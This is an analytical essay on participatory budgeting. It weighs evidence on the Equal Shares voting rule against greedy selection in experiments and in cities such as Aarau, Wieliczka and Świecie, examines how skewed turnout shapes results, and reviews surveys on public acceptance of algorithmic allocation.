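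In one problem, one set of projects raises the five stores' revenues by 12, 13, 11, 13 and 8 million shekels, and another raises them by 11, 11, 10, 13 and 10 million. A rule that maximises the total increase selects the first set, which adds 57 million rather than 55 million. A rule that does the most for the worst-off store selects the second, because its smallest increase is 10 million rather than 8 million. A third rule, the Nash product, multiplies the five increases together, which favours balance as well as size.

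The remaining two rules came from recent research on proportionality. One gives each voter a coin to split among projects, then transfers the coins from projects that drop out. The other guarantees representation to groups with similar preferences. Participants chose these two rules about 12% of the time in each country, compared with the 40% expected from random picking. The Nash product was the most popular rule, with 37% of choices in Israel and 41% in Poland, followed by the highest-total rule with 31% and 29%.

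The Nash product's lead is doubtful. Rosenfeld and Talmon report that they used only problems on which all five rules disagreed, but in each of the five problems printed in their appendix, a single set of projects has both the highest total and the highest product (in the example above, the set that adds up to 57). Either the printed figures or the labels on the answers must contain an error, so the split between these two rules means little, and the figures for the other rules need some caution too. Such an error might also help explain why the students, when ranking principles in words, put the highest total for the mall well ahead of balance between stores, although their choices had seemed to favour the Nash product. Rosenfeld and Talmon suspect that their wording of the principles was partly responsible.

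Even at face value, these results do not directly contradict those from Zurich, because Equal Shares was not among the five rules. The tasks also differed in ways that worked against proportional rules. Both proportional rules needed approval ballots, so the researchers counted each store as approving its three most profitable projects. This conversion discarded the exact revenues, which the students could see and the other three rules used. With only five stores, the task had no large minorities of the kind proportional rules protect. The students were also dividing money among other people's businesses, with nothing of their own at stake, whereas the Zurich participants had voted on projects in their own city.

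The two studies do conflict on the more general question of whether people have a strong intuition for proportionality as theorists define it. If they did, the rules designed to provide it should have done better than chance in the mall study. It seems more likely that people respond to visible features, such as a neglected district or a store that gets very little, and that they like Equal Shares when it visibly avoids these.

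Rosenfeld and Talmon's second experiment examined how to measure what voters gain. Another 80 students allocated 50,000 shekels to projects for a block of flats after seeing which projects each resident approved. When the options came from maximising total utility, 49% of choices matched a rule that counts how many approved projects each resident gets, 41% matched one based only on whether she gets any, and 3% matched one based on money spent. When the options were based on the Nash product, counting projects still led, with 38% to 22% for money spent. Cities that use Equal Shares generally measure utility by money, as Yang and colleagues did, and the Zurich students never rated a version that counts projects.

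In a third experiment, 35 students assembled their own budgets instead of choosing from a list. In both tasks, around 90% of the budgets matched one of the rules already under study, so the fixed lists had probably not distorted the earlier answers much.

### Students with little to lose

All of the fairness ratings and budget choices above come from university students, and Rosenfeld and Talmon recruited theirs mostly through computing and engineering courses. These students may be more comfortable than most people with tables, points and unfamiliar rules. Older residents, or those with less schooling, might find Equal Shares harder to follow and so trust it less.

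People may also judge invented decisions less carefully than real ones. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues had 90 students in Fribourg rate imaginary town decisions for influence, fairness and acceptance. The three ratings largely rose and fell together, as if each student had formed a single overall impression, so a fairness rating from a laboratory may partly reflect whether someone liked the scenario. The Zurich students did distinguish fairness from satisfaction, at least under Equal Shares, where their satisfaction rose with their own gains but their fairness ratings did not.

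Participants could lose at most 20 francs, and the budgets they rated came from fictitious voters, so nobody had to accept losing to actual neighbours. Aarau drew on early results from the experiment when it chose a ten-point ballot and Equal Shares for its June 2023 vote, in which residents could win or lose real projects.

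## Evidence from cities that changed their voting rule

In June 2023, Aarau had 50,000 francs to divide in its first participatory budget. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that people proposed 161 ideas. The organisers merged or cut these to 33, which together would have cost about five times the budget. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects, and the city let foreigners, teenagers over 15 and non-residents with a connection to Aarau take part. Yang and colleagues put the number of voters at about 1,800. Pournaras and colleagues count 1,703, including 1,330 residents, about 6% of Aarau's population of 22,600.

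Before the vote, the city explained Equal Shares on its website, using a text modelled on the description that had raised the rule's fairness rating among the Zurich students. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on the website of the rule's developers, the city also ran workshops for voters and proposers, where it stressed that cheaper projects would need fewer votes.

### Seventeen projects instead of seven

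Equal Shares funded 17 projects. On the same ballots, the greedy rule would have funded seven.

The most prominent loser was Wild Bees' Paradise, which would have cost 20,000 francs, or 40% of the budget. About 34% of voters gave it points, making it the third most popular project. Their equal shares of the budget came to only about 16,800 francs, so at first they could not have paid for it even if they had wanted nothing else. The completion step then raised everyone's account, but these voters had each been required to support at least two other projects, and some of their money went to those. The sixth most popular project also lost, and 12 cheaper projects replaced the two.

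The developers also report on their page that the winning projects came from every district, while the greedy rule would have funded only citywide and central ones. Pournaras and colleagues count five districts (28% of the total) that gained projects and none that lost any. The two accounts probably divide the city differently, but the outskirts gain in both.

By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 projects were complete, five had an extension, and three had fallen through, mainly because they proved impractical or too expensive. Two of those three would also have won under the greedy rule, so it is not clear that Equal Shares caused the failures.

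### What residents thought before and after

The council posted 10,000 flyers inviting residents to take a survey, and 3,592 people, about 16% of the population, answered it between January and March 2023. Some left an email address, and 808 people answered a second survey between July and September. The researchers matched 505 people across the two surveys and linked 252 of them to their ballots. Any result that depends on how someone voted therefore rests on at most 7% of the original respondents and 15% of the voters.

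Among residents who completed questionnaires both before and after the vote, the share who preferred Equal Shares rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it the fairer rule rose from 45% to 89%. A change in who answered therefore cannot explain these increases. But residents who came to dislike the process may have been less likely to complete the second questionnaire.

A bigger problem is that the questions changed. In the first survey, respondents ranked three methods, labelled "most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters", on an invented example with five voters and five projects. In the second, they saw Aarau's real results and chose between the greedy rule and two versions of Equal Shares that differed only in how they spent leftover money. If the researchers counted either version as a choice for Equal Shares, someone answering at random would have had a two-in-three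 chance of picking it. The final figures of 80% and 89% are still well above two-thirds, so most of these respondents probably preferred the Equal Shares outcome, but it is much less certain how far their opinions moved.

Other answers in the second survey were less favorable. Only 41% thought it fair that some projects with more votes went unfunded. About 56% said they understood why this had happened, and 53% understood how the rule had picked the winners. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, so the percentages depend on which scores the researchers counted as agreement, but the gap between 41% and 89% is hard to dismiss. People can prefer a list of 17 projects to a list of seven and still object to the principle behind it, which is the only justification the city can give someone who wanted the bees.

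Pournaras and colleagues report that supporters of Wild Bees' Paradise preferred Equal Shares and found it fairer. This would be stronger evidence if these supporters had lost overall, but most of them probably had at least one of their choices win, since every ballot named at least three projects and more than half the projects won. The paper also splits voters into 24 combinations of winning, losing, satisfied and dissatisfied, and in some of these the movement was towards the greedy rule. If representation and satisfaction were unrelated, a combination that pairs the top or bottom quarter on one with the top or bottom quarter on the other would contain about 16 of the 252 people, which is too few to conclude much from.

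Most respondents in Aarau had made up their minds once they saw the two sets of winners, and explaining the methods then added only about 5% to the shift. In Zurich, by contrast, fairness ratings for Equal Shares rose noticeably after students read how it worked. But Aarau's voters had already had months of explanation and saw the winners first, so the explanation had less effect on their views.

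### Altruism, compromise and the claim of causation

To find out which voters moved towards Equal Shares, Pournaras and colleagues trained a model to predict each voter's preferred rule before and after the vote from personal traits. The model was right about 86% of the time. They then measured how much each trait contributed to the predictions. Voters who switched to Equal Shares tended to be altruistic and willing to compromise. They also tended to like expressive ballots and not to have backed the bee project. Those who switched to the greedy rule tended to be self-interested, mistrustful and dissatisfied, and to have got less of what they wanted from the vote. The paper describes this as a contrast between democratic values and "democratic backsliding".

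The survey questions don't support such strong labels. Altruism was measured by a single item on how important "benefit for myself" is in choosing local projects. For compromise, respondents said which of the three methods would best make them accept a result in which neither of their two projects had won. That question is already about the legitimacy of voting rules, so the answers should be expected to help predict opinions of those rules. Satisfaction and views of the ballot were measured in the second survey, by which time they could just as well be effects of liking the result. A resident who wanted the bee project, which lost, and now prefers the rule under which it would have won may be thinking of her own interests, or she may believe that a city should fund the third most popular of 33 projects.

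Pournaras and colleagues call their evidence causal, but the study's design does not justify that. Everyone in Aarau voted under the same rule, and there was no comparison group that voted under the greedy rule or answered both surveys without a vote in between. Over those months, residents also saw the city's campaign for Equal Shares. After the vote, the city published charts of how the budget was distributed across districts, modelled on the ones that had lowered the greedy rule's fairness rating in Zurich. Ranking traits by how much they improve a prediction also does not show whether any of them changes people's minds. None helped very much, since removing the most useful one lowered the models' predictive score by less than five points.

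### Routine and unfamiliar procedures

Residents may also judge a new procedure differently because it is new. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues compared four Swiss studies, including the student experiments in Fribourg and Zurich. In traditional votes on routine municipal decisions, people judged input, throughput and output legitimacy together. In participatory budgeting, which was unfamiliar, they judged the three separately and seemed to evaluate the process more actively. The perceived fairness of the procedure was crucial in both settings, but how much it mattered to have influence and to like the result depended on the kind of process.

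If novelty makes people examine a procedure, residents may value a fair count most in the first year after their city switches rules, and a survey taken just after the launch would overstate how much they will care about it later. But besides novelty, the studies also differed in the people they questioned and the decisions those people judged. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues also found that a fair process could not fully make up for an outcome people disliked, with or without Equal Shares.

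### Wieliczka and Świecie

Two Polish towns used Equal Shares in the same year as Aarau, each with a budget four to five times as large.

 

| | Wieliczka, April | Aarau, June | Świecie, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty (€220,000) | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 złoty (€250,000) |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 | 2,553 |
| Ballot | Approve any number | Ten points, at least three projects | Approve at least three |
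| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Funded by Equal Shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Greedy rule, same ballots | 23 | 7 | 9 |

Wieliczka was the first to use the new rule, in a vote on environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by the rule's developers, found that 18% of voters got none of the projects they had approved. Under the greedy rule, it would have been 28%. The greedy rule would also have left the south of the municipality without a project.

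The same analysis also shows why losing projects lost. Supporters of a "green lesson" in the village of Mietniów had 49,998 złoty left for a project that cost 50,000. Many of them had also voted for a flowering meadow and a larger planting scheme, and had spent part of their money on those. This explanation is precise enough to check, but it omits that the two-złoty shortfall depended largely on where the procedure had to stop. The completion step had been raising every account one złoty at a time, from about 151 to 313. One more złoty each would probably have paid for the lesson, but the town had less than 5,000 złoty of its real budget left.

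Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project. If that project failed, their share of the money could not be spent on another. Świecie therefore required at least three approvals (*Świecie 2023*). This gives each voter's share more projects it can fund, but it may also push voters to approve projects they care little about, and Equal Shares can then spend part of their share on those projects.

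Świecie also excluded any project whose share of the vote was less than a third of its share of the budget. This test excluded one project, which 14.7% of voters supported and which would have cost 48.2% of the budget. The test limits how much of the budget the completion step can give to a project backed by a small group.

### Recounting votes under another rule

No town has held the same vote under both rules, so the greedy figures in the table come from recounting ballots cast under Equal Shares. Researchers have also recounted older greedy elections under Equal Shares. Skowron reports on more than 650 of these elections in *Metoda Równych Udziałów*, a presentation in Polish. On average, 59% of voters would have been more satisfied under Equal Shares and 17% less satisfied. The number of voters with no winning project would have fallen by 10% on average.

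*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports 23.8% more winning projects and a 21.9% gain in how well the winners represent voters' preferences. These figures appear to be averages over many elections, since the number of winners in Aarau more than doubled, but Pournaras does not explain the calculation. For Aarau alone, Pournaras and colleagues report a 19% gain in representation, measured by the share of a voter's points that went to winning projects.

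The choice of measure affects all these results. Faliszewski and colleagues found that in Warsaw, Equal Shares comes out ahead when researchers count projects and behind when they count money.

Because a recount uses the same ballots and projects, the rule alone accounts for any difference between the two lists of winners. But it requires assuming that people would have voted the same way, and proposed the same projects, whichever rule the city had announced.

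Recounts of old ballots may not show what would happen under Equal Shares, because people may vote differently under the new rule. Unlike the greedy rule, Equal Shares makes a voter help pay for the winning projects she approves, out of her share of the budget. If she expects a popular project to win anyway, she might leave it off her ballot and save her money for something else. If many people did this, popular projects could lose, and the recounts would not reveal that risk.

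Proposers can also adapt to the voting rule. The average project in Aarau asked for about 14% of the budget, roughly half the typical share in 345 earlier elections that used the greedy rule. Aarau differs from those cities in other ways, but its proposers had heard that cheap projects would do well. If the city had announced the greedy rule, they might have asked for more money, and the list of projects from which the recount picked its seven winners would have been different.

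### What the cheaper projects displace

Funding more projects does not necessarily make better use of the money. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that Equal Shares is likely to select more projects than the greedy rule, but less popular ones. In Pournaras's summary of research on the 345 elections, welfare, education and culture gain under fairer rules, while infrastructure and sustainable development lose because their projects cost more.

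The research sorts projects by labels such as "health" or "public transit", which describe the area a project serves but not how much good it does there. A dozen small events might help more or fewer people than one cycle path, and the path might still be in use twenty years later. Novelty is also hard to value, because a kind of project that rarely won before may have been neglected or may just have had little support.

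Pournaras suggests splitting large projects into stages, so that residents could fund a network of cycle lanes over several rounds. This would also let voters stop a project that was going badly. But the first stretch of a cycle lane may be of little use without the second, which next year's voters may not fund.

### Adoption since 2023

Other places have followed, including Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how 38 residents used an adapted version of Equal Shares in Winterthur's 2025 culture fund to divide 378,901 francs among 43 projects. In April 2025 the University of Warsaw reported that the Polish city of Pruszków had adopted Equal Shares for its entire participatory budget, about 2.2 million złoty. Skowron, who helped devise the rule, told the university that the surrounding county had used it first and that the city was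 following the county's good experience.

None of these accounts mentions a repeal or a formal dispute. That is mildly encouraging, but most of the accounts come from people who developed the rule or helped cities use it, and they had little reason to look for failures. An independent study of a council that rejected Equal Shares, or tried it once and returned to its old rule, would be more useful than another success story.

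In the field votes, unlike in the laboratory, residents lost projects they had worked on and councils had to defend the result in public. A city that already splits its budget among districts could go further by assigning the two rules to districts at random and announcing each district's rule before anyone proposes a project. Differences in proposals, votes and acceptance would then be much easier to attribute to the rule. The city would also need to survey residents on the losing side again after a few years. Aarau's second survey closed in September 2023, about three months after the vote, when most residents could not yet have known which of the winning projects the city would deliver.

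## Who takes part, and how absent voters change the result

About 6% of Aarau's residents voted in 2023, which is a respectable turnout for participatory budgeting. In Boston's 2025–26 round, 4,919 people voted, or 7.3 per thousand residents, according to the Boston Office of Participatory Budgeting's *Ideas in Action Cycle 2 Evaluation 2025-26* (2026). Pabulib, a public library of budget ballots, records 61,668 votes in the citywide part of the 2025 vote in Warsaw, which has about 1.8 million people. Radio Kraków's *Krakowianie wybrali. Znamy wyniki budżetu obywatelskiego 2025* (2025) puts turnout in Kraków at 12%. Electorates this small often fail to represent the whole town because they differ from the residents who don't vote.

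### Voters compared with residents

In 2009, Chicago's 49th ward became the first place in the United States to adopt participatory budgeting. New York followed two years later, and by 2014–15 the process covered 24 of its council districts. *Participatory Budgeting in the United States* (Stewart, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared the Chicago voters with the ward's population, and the Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget* did the same for New York.

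| | Budget voters | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicago's 49th ward, 2012** | | |
| White | 70% | 37% |
| Black | 6% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 4.5% | 24% |
| Homeowners | Over 70% | 30% |
| **New York, 2014–15** | | |
| People of colour | 57% | 66% |
| Income under $50,000 | 44% | 45% |
| Born outside the US | 28% | 38% |

White residents and homeowners dominated the Chicago vote, although both are minorities in the ward. New York's voters resembled the local population much more closely and matched it on income. Both findings come from voluntary surveys, and the Chicago survey reached only 479 of 1,324 voters. The office of the ward's city council member disputed its results for that reason.

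New York's figures look better when compared with local elections. People of colour were under-represented among budget voters, but they made up only 47% of voters in local elections. In one district during the 2011–12 pilot, 22% of budget voters had household incomes below $10,000, compared with 4% of those who had voted in the previous council election, according to the Urban Justice Center's *PBNYC Data Summary* (2012). Without the budget vote, a council member chosen by that second group would have allocated the money, so the vote probably gave poorer residents more say. It did not give every group an equal say, which fits Su's argument in *Beyond Inclusion* (2017) that the New York process both disrupted and maintained racial hierarchies.

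In Boston, 18.3 of every thousand Jamaica Plain residents voted, compared with 2.8 in Roxbury. White residents, people in their twenties and thirties, and higher earners were all overrepresented, yet the evaluation concludes that "Voters represented Boston residents." Its demographic figures come almost entirely from people who voted online, so they leave out most of the 439 who used paper ballots, many of whom came through groups that work with Haitian, Chinese and Brazilian residents. The electorate was therefore probably a little closer in makeup to the city's population than the charts suggest, but 9% of the voters cannot have made up the whole difference.

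### Hearing, proposing and screening

Many residents are lost long before the vote, some because they never hear about it. How people hear about it also affects who comes. In New York, 72% of voters who had heard about the process online were white, compared with 43% of all voters. Among those who had heard through a school, 75% were people of colour, and half faced a barrier to voting in regular elections, such as being too young or not a citizen. Door-knocking also reached poorer residents, but it was the method districts used least to invite people to their first meetings.

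The Boston evaluation found a similar divide. Word of mouth and advertisements worked better with white residents, while community organisations, youth centres and schools worked better with Asian, Black and Latino residents. Word of mouth was the most common source, named by 38% of voters, against 15% for community organisations. If voters mostly tell people like themselves, a skewed electorate will tend to recruit more people from the groups that already vote most. Habit may add to this. In the City of Gdańsk's survey report, *Raport z badania ankietowego Budżet Obywatelski 2023*, 55% of voters said they took part because they regularly vote in each edition.

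Proposing a project takes more effort than voting. In Warsaw, it requires an application and signatures from other residents. People with higher education submitted 88% of the projects there and cast 78% of the votes, according to an evaluation of the city's fifth edition that McDonough cites. Getting people to attend a meeting may be harder than getting them to propose ideas. At the assemblies in New York's pilot, about 80% or more of the Black, Asian and Latino participants made a specific proposal.

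Officials then screen the ideas. Kraków put 737 of 1,152 proposals on the ballot in 2025. Poznań, where residents of any age can propose projects, kept 171 of 265, according to the City of Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026). About 68% of its district projects passed the screening, but only 52% of its citywide ones did. These totals do not show whether proposals from poorer or less educated residents fail more often. They might, because people who know how a city estimates costs and writes its rules have an advantage. Members of small Warsaw groups that had proposed projects on men's mental health and LGBTQ+ representation told McDonough that officials' decisions sometimes seemed inconsistent. They also complained that voters rarely click past the first page of a long ballot.

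Rules about what the money can buy may discourage people from taking part before they propose anything. In Chicago, the money could pay for paving or playgrounds but not for teachers or childcare. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier account, which says that many community groups stayed away because the permitted projects could not meet the main needs of minority residents.

### Why Porto Alegre was different

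Porto Alegre's process drew in many poor residents and grew from fewer than a thousand participants in its first years to more than 14,000 in 2000. The poor residents had a good deal to gain. Stewart and colleagues report that the share of households with sewer and water connections rose from 75% in 1988 to 98% in 1997.

The city also divided money among its regions by a formula, the Quality of Life Index, which favoured those with more poverty, worse infrastructure and higher participation. This gave residents of poor neighbourhoods a reason to turn up, and people nearby could see what they got for it. Rebecca Abers, who studied the process, described how residents who had ignored the early rounds joined in after seeing the results, which she called the "demonstrative effect".

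Porto Alegre is hard to compare directly with New York because neither Stewart and colleagues nor McDonough breaks attendance down by income. The effect of the meetings is also hard to separate from that of a government committed to building in the slums. When another party came to power, many officials stopped attending, the meetings' share of the budget shrank, and more projects came from the government. European cities that copy the meetings but offer 1% of a local budget are unlikely to get the same turnout from the poor.

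### What Chicago's 49th ward funded

*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* cites the 49th ward as a case where biased turnout led to low-priority projects that favoured particular demographic groups, but the original study supports only part of this claim.

Each Chicago alderman controls about $1.3 million a year for public works. Stewart and colleagues compared how the 49th ward spent its money from 2010 to 2012 with how aldermen spent theirs in the other 49 wards. Roads received 40% of the money in the 49th ward and 58% elsewhere. Projects such as community gardens, dog parks and murals, which a budgeting textbook classes as low priority, received 36% in the 49th ward. In the other wards, everything except roads, safety and sidewalks received less than 6%.

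This comparison is between voters and aldermen, so it cannot show what the absent residents would have chosen. A change in the ballot also suggests that turnout was not the only influence. In the first year, residents voted on each street separately, and roads got 16% of the money. The next year, they voted on what share of the budget should go to resurfacing, and roads got 57%. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that priorities may simply have shifted. But the make-up of the voters was fairly stable between 2010 and 2012, so similar electorates produced very different budgets.

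The projects also did not clearly go to white or affluent areas. The census tract that received the most, about $644,000, had a median income below the ward's, and 44% of its residents were white. Most of its money went on a playground and a traffic signal. Across the 13 tracts in the study's table, funding for projects other than street resurfacing has a rank correlation of about −0.08 with median income and about −0.19 with the white share of the population. With so few tracts, neither correlation differs meaningfully from zero.

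The spending was still uneven. Gardens, playgrounds and dog parks clustered in a few tracts, while others got little beyond bike lanes, bike racks and repairs. The tract with the largest Black share of residents (50%) ranked tenth in funding for projects other than resurfacing. Stewart and colleagues had no record of where voters lived, and a project's location does not show who benefits, since a dog park in a mixed neighbourhood may mainly serve homeowners. The study does not establish that the ward's badly skewed electorate caused its unusual budget.

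Reweighting recorded ballots to match the population would be a more direct test. Warsaw's files in Pabulib include voters' ages, for example, so a researcher could recount the vote with each age group weighted to its share of the population. The researcher would still have to assume that nonvoters want the same things as voters their age.

### Removing voters at random

The ballot-format experiment in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* also tested how much results depend on who happens to vote. About 1,800 participants each voted in one of four invented elections, two with ten projects and two with 20, all with a budget of 500,000. The projects came from real votes, and each participant received a random address on a map of the city. Each election was run with six ballot formats, making 24 combinations of about 75 voters each. On average, 58 voters per combination passed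 a check on whether they could recall basic facts about their own vote.

For each combination, the researchers drew 40 voters at random, worked out the winners under the greedy rule and Equal Shares, and repeated this 200 times. They also tried samples of 30, 20 and 10. To measure how much the winners varied, they used entropy. If a project wins in a fraction f of the draws, its entropy is

−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

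This score is 0 for a project that always wins or always loses, and 1 for a project that wins half the time. A project that wins in 95% of draws scores about 0.29. The average score over all projects measures how unstable a rule is.

Under Equal Shares, counting only a quarter to a half of the voters rarely changed the list of winning projects. Most projects won in nearly every draw of voters or in almost none. The greedy rule's results changed much more, except that with knapsack ballots it was about as stable as Equal Shares in two of the four elections.

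Some of this stability may come from how the researchers measured utility. On approval ballots, they counted each approved project as one unit of utility whatever it cost, so Equal Shares favoured projects with a low cost per supporter. In one of the ten-project elections, costs ran from 24,000 to 320,000. Gaps that large can outweigh the changes in support from dropping some voters, which would let the same cheap projects keep winning. The researchers noticed that expensive projects rarely won under Equal Shares and left open whether this would hold if utility rose with cost, as it usually does when cities use the rule.

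A bigger limitation is that removing voters at random leaves the make-up of the electorate roughly unchanged. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the residents, its members vote at rate t, and everyone else votes at rate u. The group's share of the voters is then

s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·u)

If a group votes at the same rate as everyone else, its share of the votes matches its share of the residents, however low turnout is, and absent voters change the result only by chance. If the group votes at half the rate of everyone else, a group with 40% of the residents has 25% of the votes. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption of uniform participation is unlikely to hold in reality.

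Low turnout in one group can affect the result more under Equal Shares than under the greedy rule, because a group's money depends on how many of its members vote. In the earlier ten-voter example, the absence of two Southerners changed the result under Equal Shares but not under the greedy rule, which gave the South nothing even when they voted. In the Chicago survey, Black residents made up 28% of the ward but 6% of respondents. If the survey was accurate, Equal Shares would have put about $60,000 of every million dollars in Black voters' accounts, compared with $280,000 if all groups had voted at the same rate. A city that adopts Equal Shares to protect minorities therefore has more reason to worry about who votes than a city that uses the greedy rule.

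### What cities can do about turnout

When more people are allowed to vote, some of them do. In New York in 2014–15, 12% of budget voters were under 18 and 10% were not citizens. But the right to vote is not enough to bring in every group. The 49th ward admitted non-citizens and 16-year-olds, held a meeting in Spanish and printed Spanish ballots, yet Hispanic residents were only 4.5% of respondents. Warsaw has no minimum age, and some of its voters are recorded as aged zero. Pabulib's note on the data suggests that parents cast these votes for their children. If so, the rule gives some adults an extra vote.

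Paper ballots can reach people who would not use a website. New York now also has a citywide process, The People's Money, open to everyone aged 11 or over whatever their immigration status. Of the 131,527 votes cast in that process, 112,946 were on paper, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Annual Report* for 2025. Kraków's votes split almost evenly between paper and online. Marseille held its first vote online, in its poorer northern districts, and officials blamed the online format for low turnout. For the second vote, the city added paper ballots and mobile ballot boxes, and more than 15,000 people voted, most of them in person. McDonough does not give the turnout for the first vote, so it is unclear how much turnout improved.

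Paper ballots also need people to distribute them. New York worked with 82 partner organisations, which hosted 122 ballot boxes. About 30% of the voters who answered the commission's survey identified as Black, 16% as Asian and 15% as white. The Hispanic share is uncertain, because the report gives 28.7% in its text and 34.3% in a chart. The commission suspects that fear of deportation made immigrants reluctant to answer a government survey. If so, one of the groups most at risk of exclusion is also among the hardest to count. Online publicity can outweigh months of local work. In Boston, a single social media post by the Better Budget Alliance, a campaign group, brought in about 400 votes, nearly as many as all the paper ballots.

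South Dublin tried to increase participation through people residents already knew. Community development workers promoted workshops to local groups, and a professional facilitator helped residents turn ideas into proposals. Council staff and councillors told McDonough that this reached people who would otherwise have stayed away.

McDonough had trouble recruiting interviewees, especially from marginalised groups, so reduced Marseille from a full case study to a short example. In Dublin, McDonough interviewed only two politicians and seven officials, so the evidence that outreach worked for marginalised residents comes from people who ran or supported the programme. In Warsaw, where McDonough did interview four participants, several interviewees saw no particular barrier for poorer residents, despite the evaluation's figures on education.

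Selection by lot can correct some imbalances in who turns up. For The People's Money, New York drew 107 residents by lot to sit on assemblies, balancing them by age, gender, race, ethnicity and education. The lottery included only the roughly 1,500 people who had applied. Staff made most of the cuts, reducing some 3,700 submissions to 437 eligible ideas, before the assemblies chose 46 projects for the ballot. Ghent in Belgium, which uses panels chosen by lot to advise on projects, found that the highly educated and people aged 25 to 59 were still over-represented, though a high proportion of panel members had never taken part in city activities before.

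New York also limits the effect of unequal turnout by setting each borough's budget in advance according to population and poverty. In 2025, dividing the $4 million in proportion to votes would have given the Bronx about $892,000 instead of $1 million, and Staten Island about $344,000 instead of $190,000. Giving larger Equal Shares accounts to voters in low-turnout districts would have a similar effect within a single citywide vote.

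However, weights only affect the ballots that people cast. If the few voters in a poor district are mostly its homeowners and graduates, extra weight gives them more power and does little for their neighbours. A city that can afford only one remedy would probably do better to send people with paper ballots to schools and community groups, because that can reach people who would not otherwise vote. But the evidence for this is correlational, and none of these cities compared similar neighbourhoods with and without the extra outreach.

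### When people choose not to vote

Some residents who stay away have good reasons. La Follette School's *Chicago's participatory budgeting a positive, but incomplete, step toward inclusion* describes fieldwork in the 49th ward by a researcher named Garcia. Many people Garcia met doubted that the city would finish the projects or distribute the money fairly, and this distrust was more common among Latino and Black residents. One man asked in Spanish, "Why [vote] if you are not going to do it?" A Black woman said, "It's not going to be for this part of the neighborhood."

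Some people may not vote because they have more urgent problems. Officials in Marseille said that some residents were too worried about work, food and safety to give a budget vote much thought. The choice of projects can also make voting seem pointless. *Towards a PB+* (2026), a memo on New York's participatory budgeting process, says it has widened the electorate but argues that its list of projects trains people to "think small". Residents may be right to decide that a vote on murals is not worth an evening.

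Any remedy that assigns views to people who did not vote faces a serious objection, because it may count a refusal to take part as an endorsement. This could happen if a city assumes that a non-voter wants what her neighbours want, or has an AI model vote for her. Officials can also use turnout drives to claim support for a process that offers residents very little.

But someone who refuses to vote still has a claim to the money. The woman in Chicago expected her part of the neighbourhood to get nothing, and a city that divides the budget only among those who voted helps to make that happen. It could instead set aside money for her area according to need, whether or not she votes, though someone would still have to decide how to spend it.

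Turnout figures do not show whether non-voters refused to take part, never heard about the vote, or could not reach a ballot box. Gdańsk's survey sensibly asks non-voters for their reasons, but the people who want nothing to do with the city are probably the least likely to answer.

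## Survey experiments on accepting an AI's allocation

A city that sets money aside for residents who did not vote could let an AI decide how to spend it. Most of what researchers know about how people would react comes from survey experiments. Respondents read a short scenario, called a vignette, in which one detail varies, such as whether a person or a computer decides. They then say who they would rather have decide, or rate a decision that has gone for or against them. Most people reject the AI in some studies and choose it in others, largely because the researchers compared it with different alternatives.

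### A person or an algorithm

When people face a simple choice between a human decision-maker and an algorithm, they usually pick the human. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving a serious risk. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. Brief information about the person's expertise raised that majority by three percentage points, brief information about the data behind the algorithm lowered it by 11 points, and both together lowered it by eight.

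*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier, preliminary study, found people about equally divided when they knew nothing about either decision-maker. The two studies used different samples and decisions, so no single figure for support means much. But in both, a few words about the data moved people towards the algorithm. Those words told respondents that the algorithm was well informed, which is a reason to trust its competence. Their effect is a poor guide to how people would react if they learned how the algorithm weighs one claim against another.

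Neither study was specifically about dividing scarce goods, but *Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative* was. It had more than 1,400 participants and covered five goods and five ways of allocating them, and its title gives the result. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo found similar opinions in Spain in *Do we want to be governed by algorithms?*, a survey of 3,077 adults. Respondents ranked AI last as a way of making public decisions, behind elected representatives, citizen participation and experts. They mildly favoured it only for simple, routine administrative tasks, which participatory budgeting is not, and their opposition grew as decisions became more complex and more democratic.

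### Tutors for some of the pupils

*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) compared an algorithm with other ways of allocating a scarce resource. The study asked 4,378 American parents about a hypothetical school district that could not afford tutors for every pupil who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm to predict which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade, the first year of high school. The algorithm would replace one of four existing methods, chosen at random for each parent: a school counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a simple rule with an income cut-off, or a weighted lottery. All the methods took account of family finances and school performance, so they differed mainly in how they used this information.

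In every comparison, a majority of parents thought the algorithm was fairer. The majority was 81% against the lottery and 61% against the simple rule, but only 54% and 56% against the two methods that rely on someone who knows the child. Much of the algorithm's success in this study therefore came from the unpopularity of the lottery and the simple rule.

Parents disliked the lottery because it could give a tutor to a child who did not need one. In other experiments, most people avoided a lottery if they could tell themselves that an alternative with the same odds was not random, which suggests that people are uneasy with chance itself. Many scholars recommend lotteries because they leave no room for favouritism, so the public's sense of fairness differs here from a common philosophical view of it.

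Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than parent requests, compared with 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figures for liberals and conservatives were 62% and 32%. Less educated parents were the ones who liked the request system, although Johnson and Zhang had expected them to distrust it because schools tend to respond to confident, well-off parents. Nearly everyone wanted the tutors to go to the neediest pupils, but parents disagreed over whether records or personal acquaintance would identify those pupils. "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does," wrote one conservative parent.

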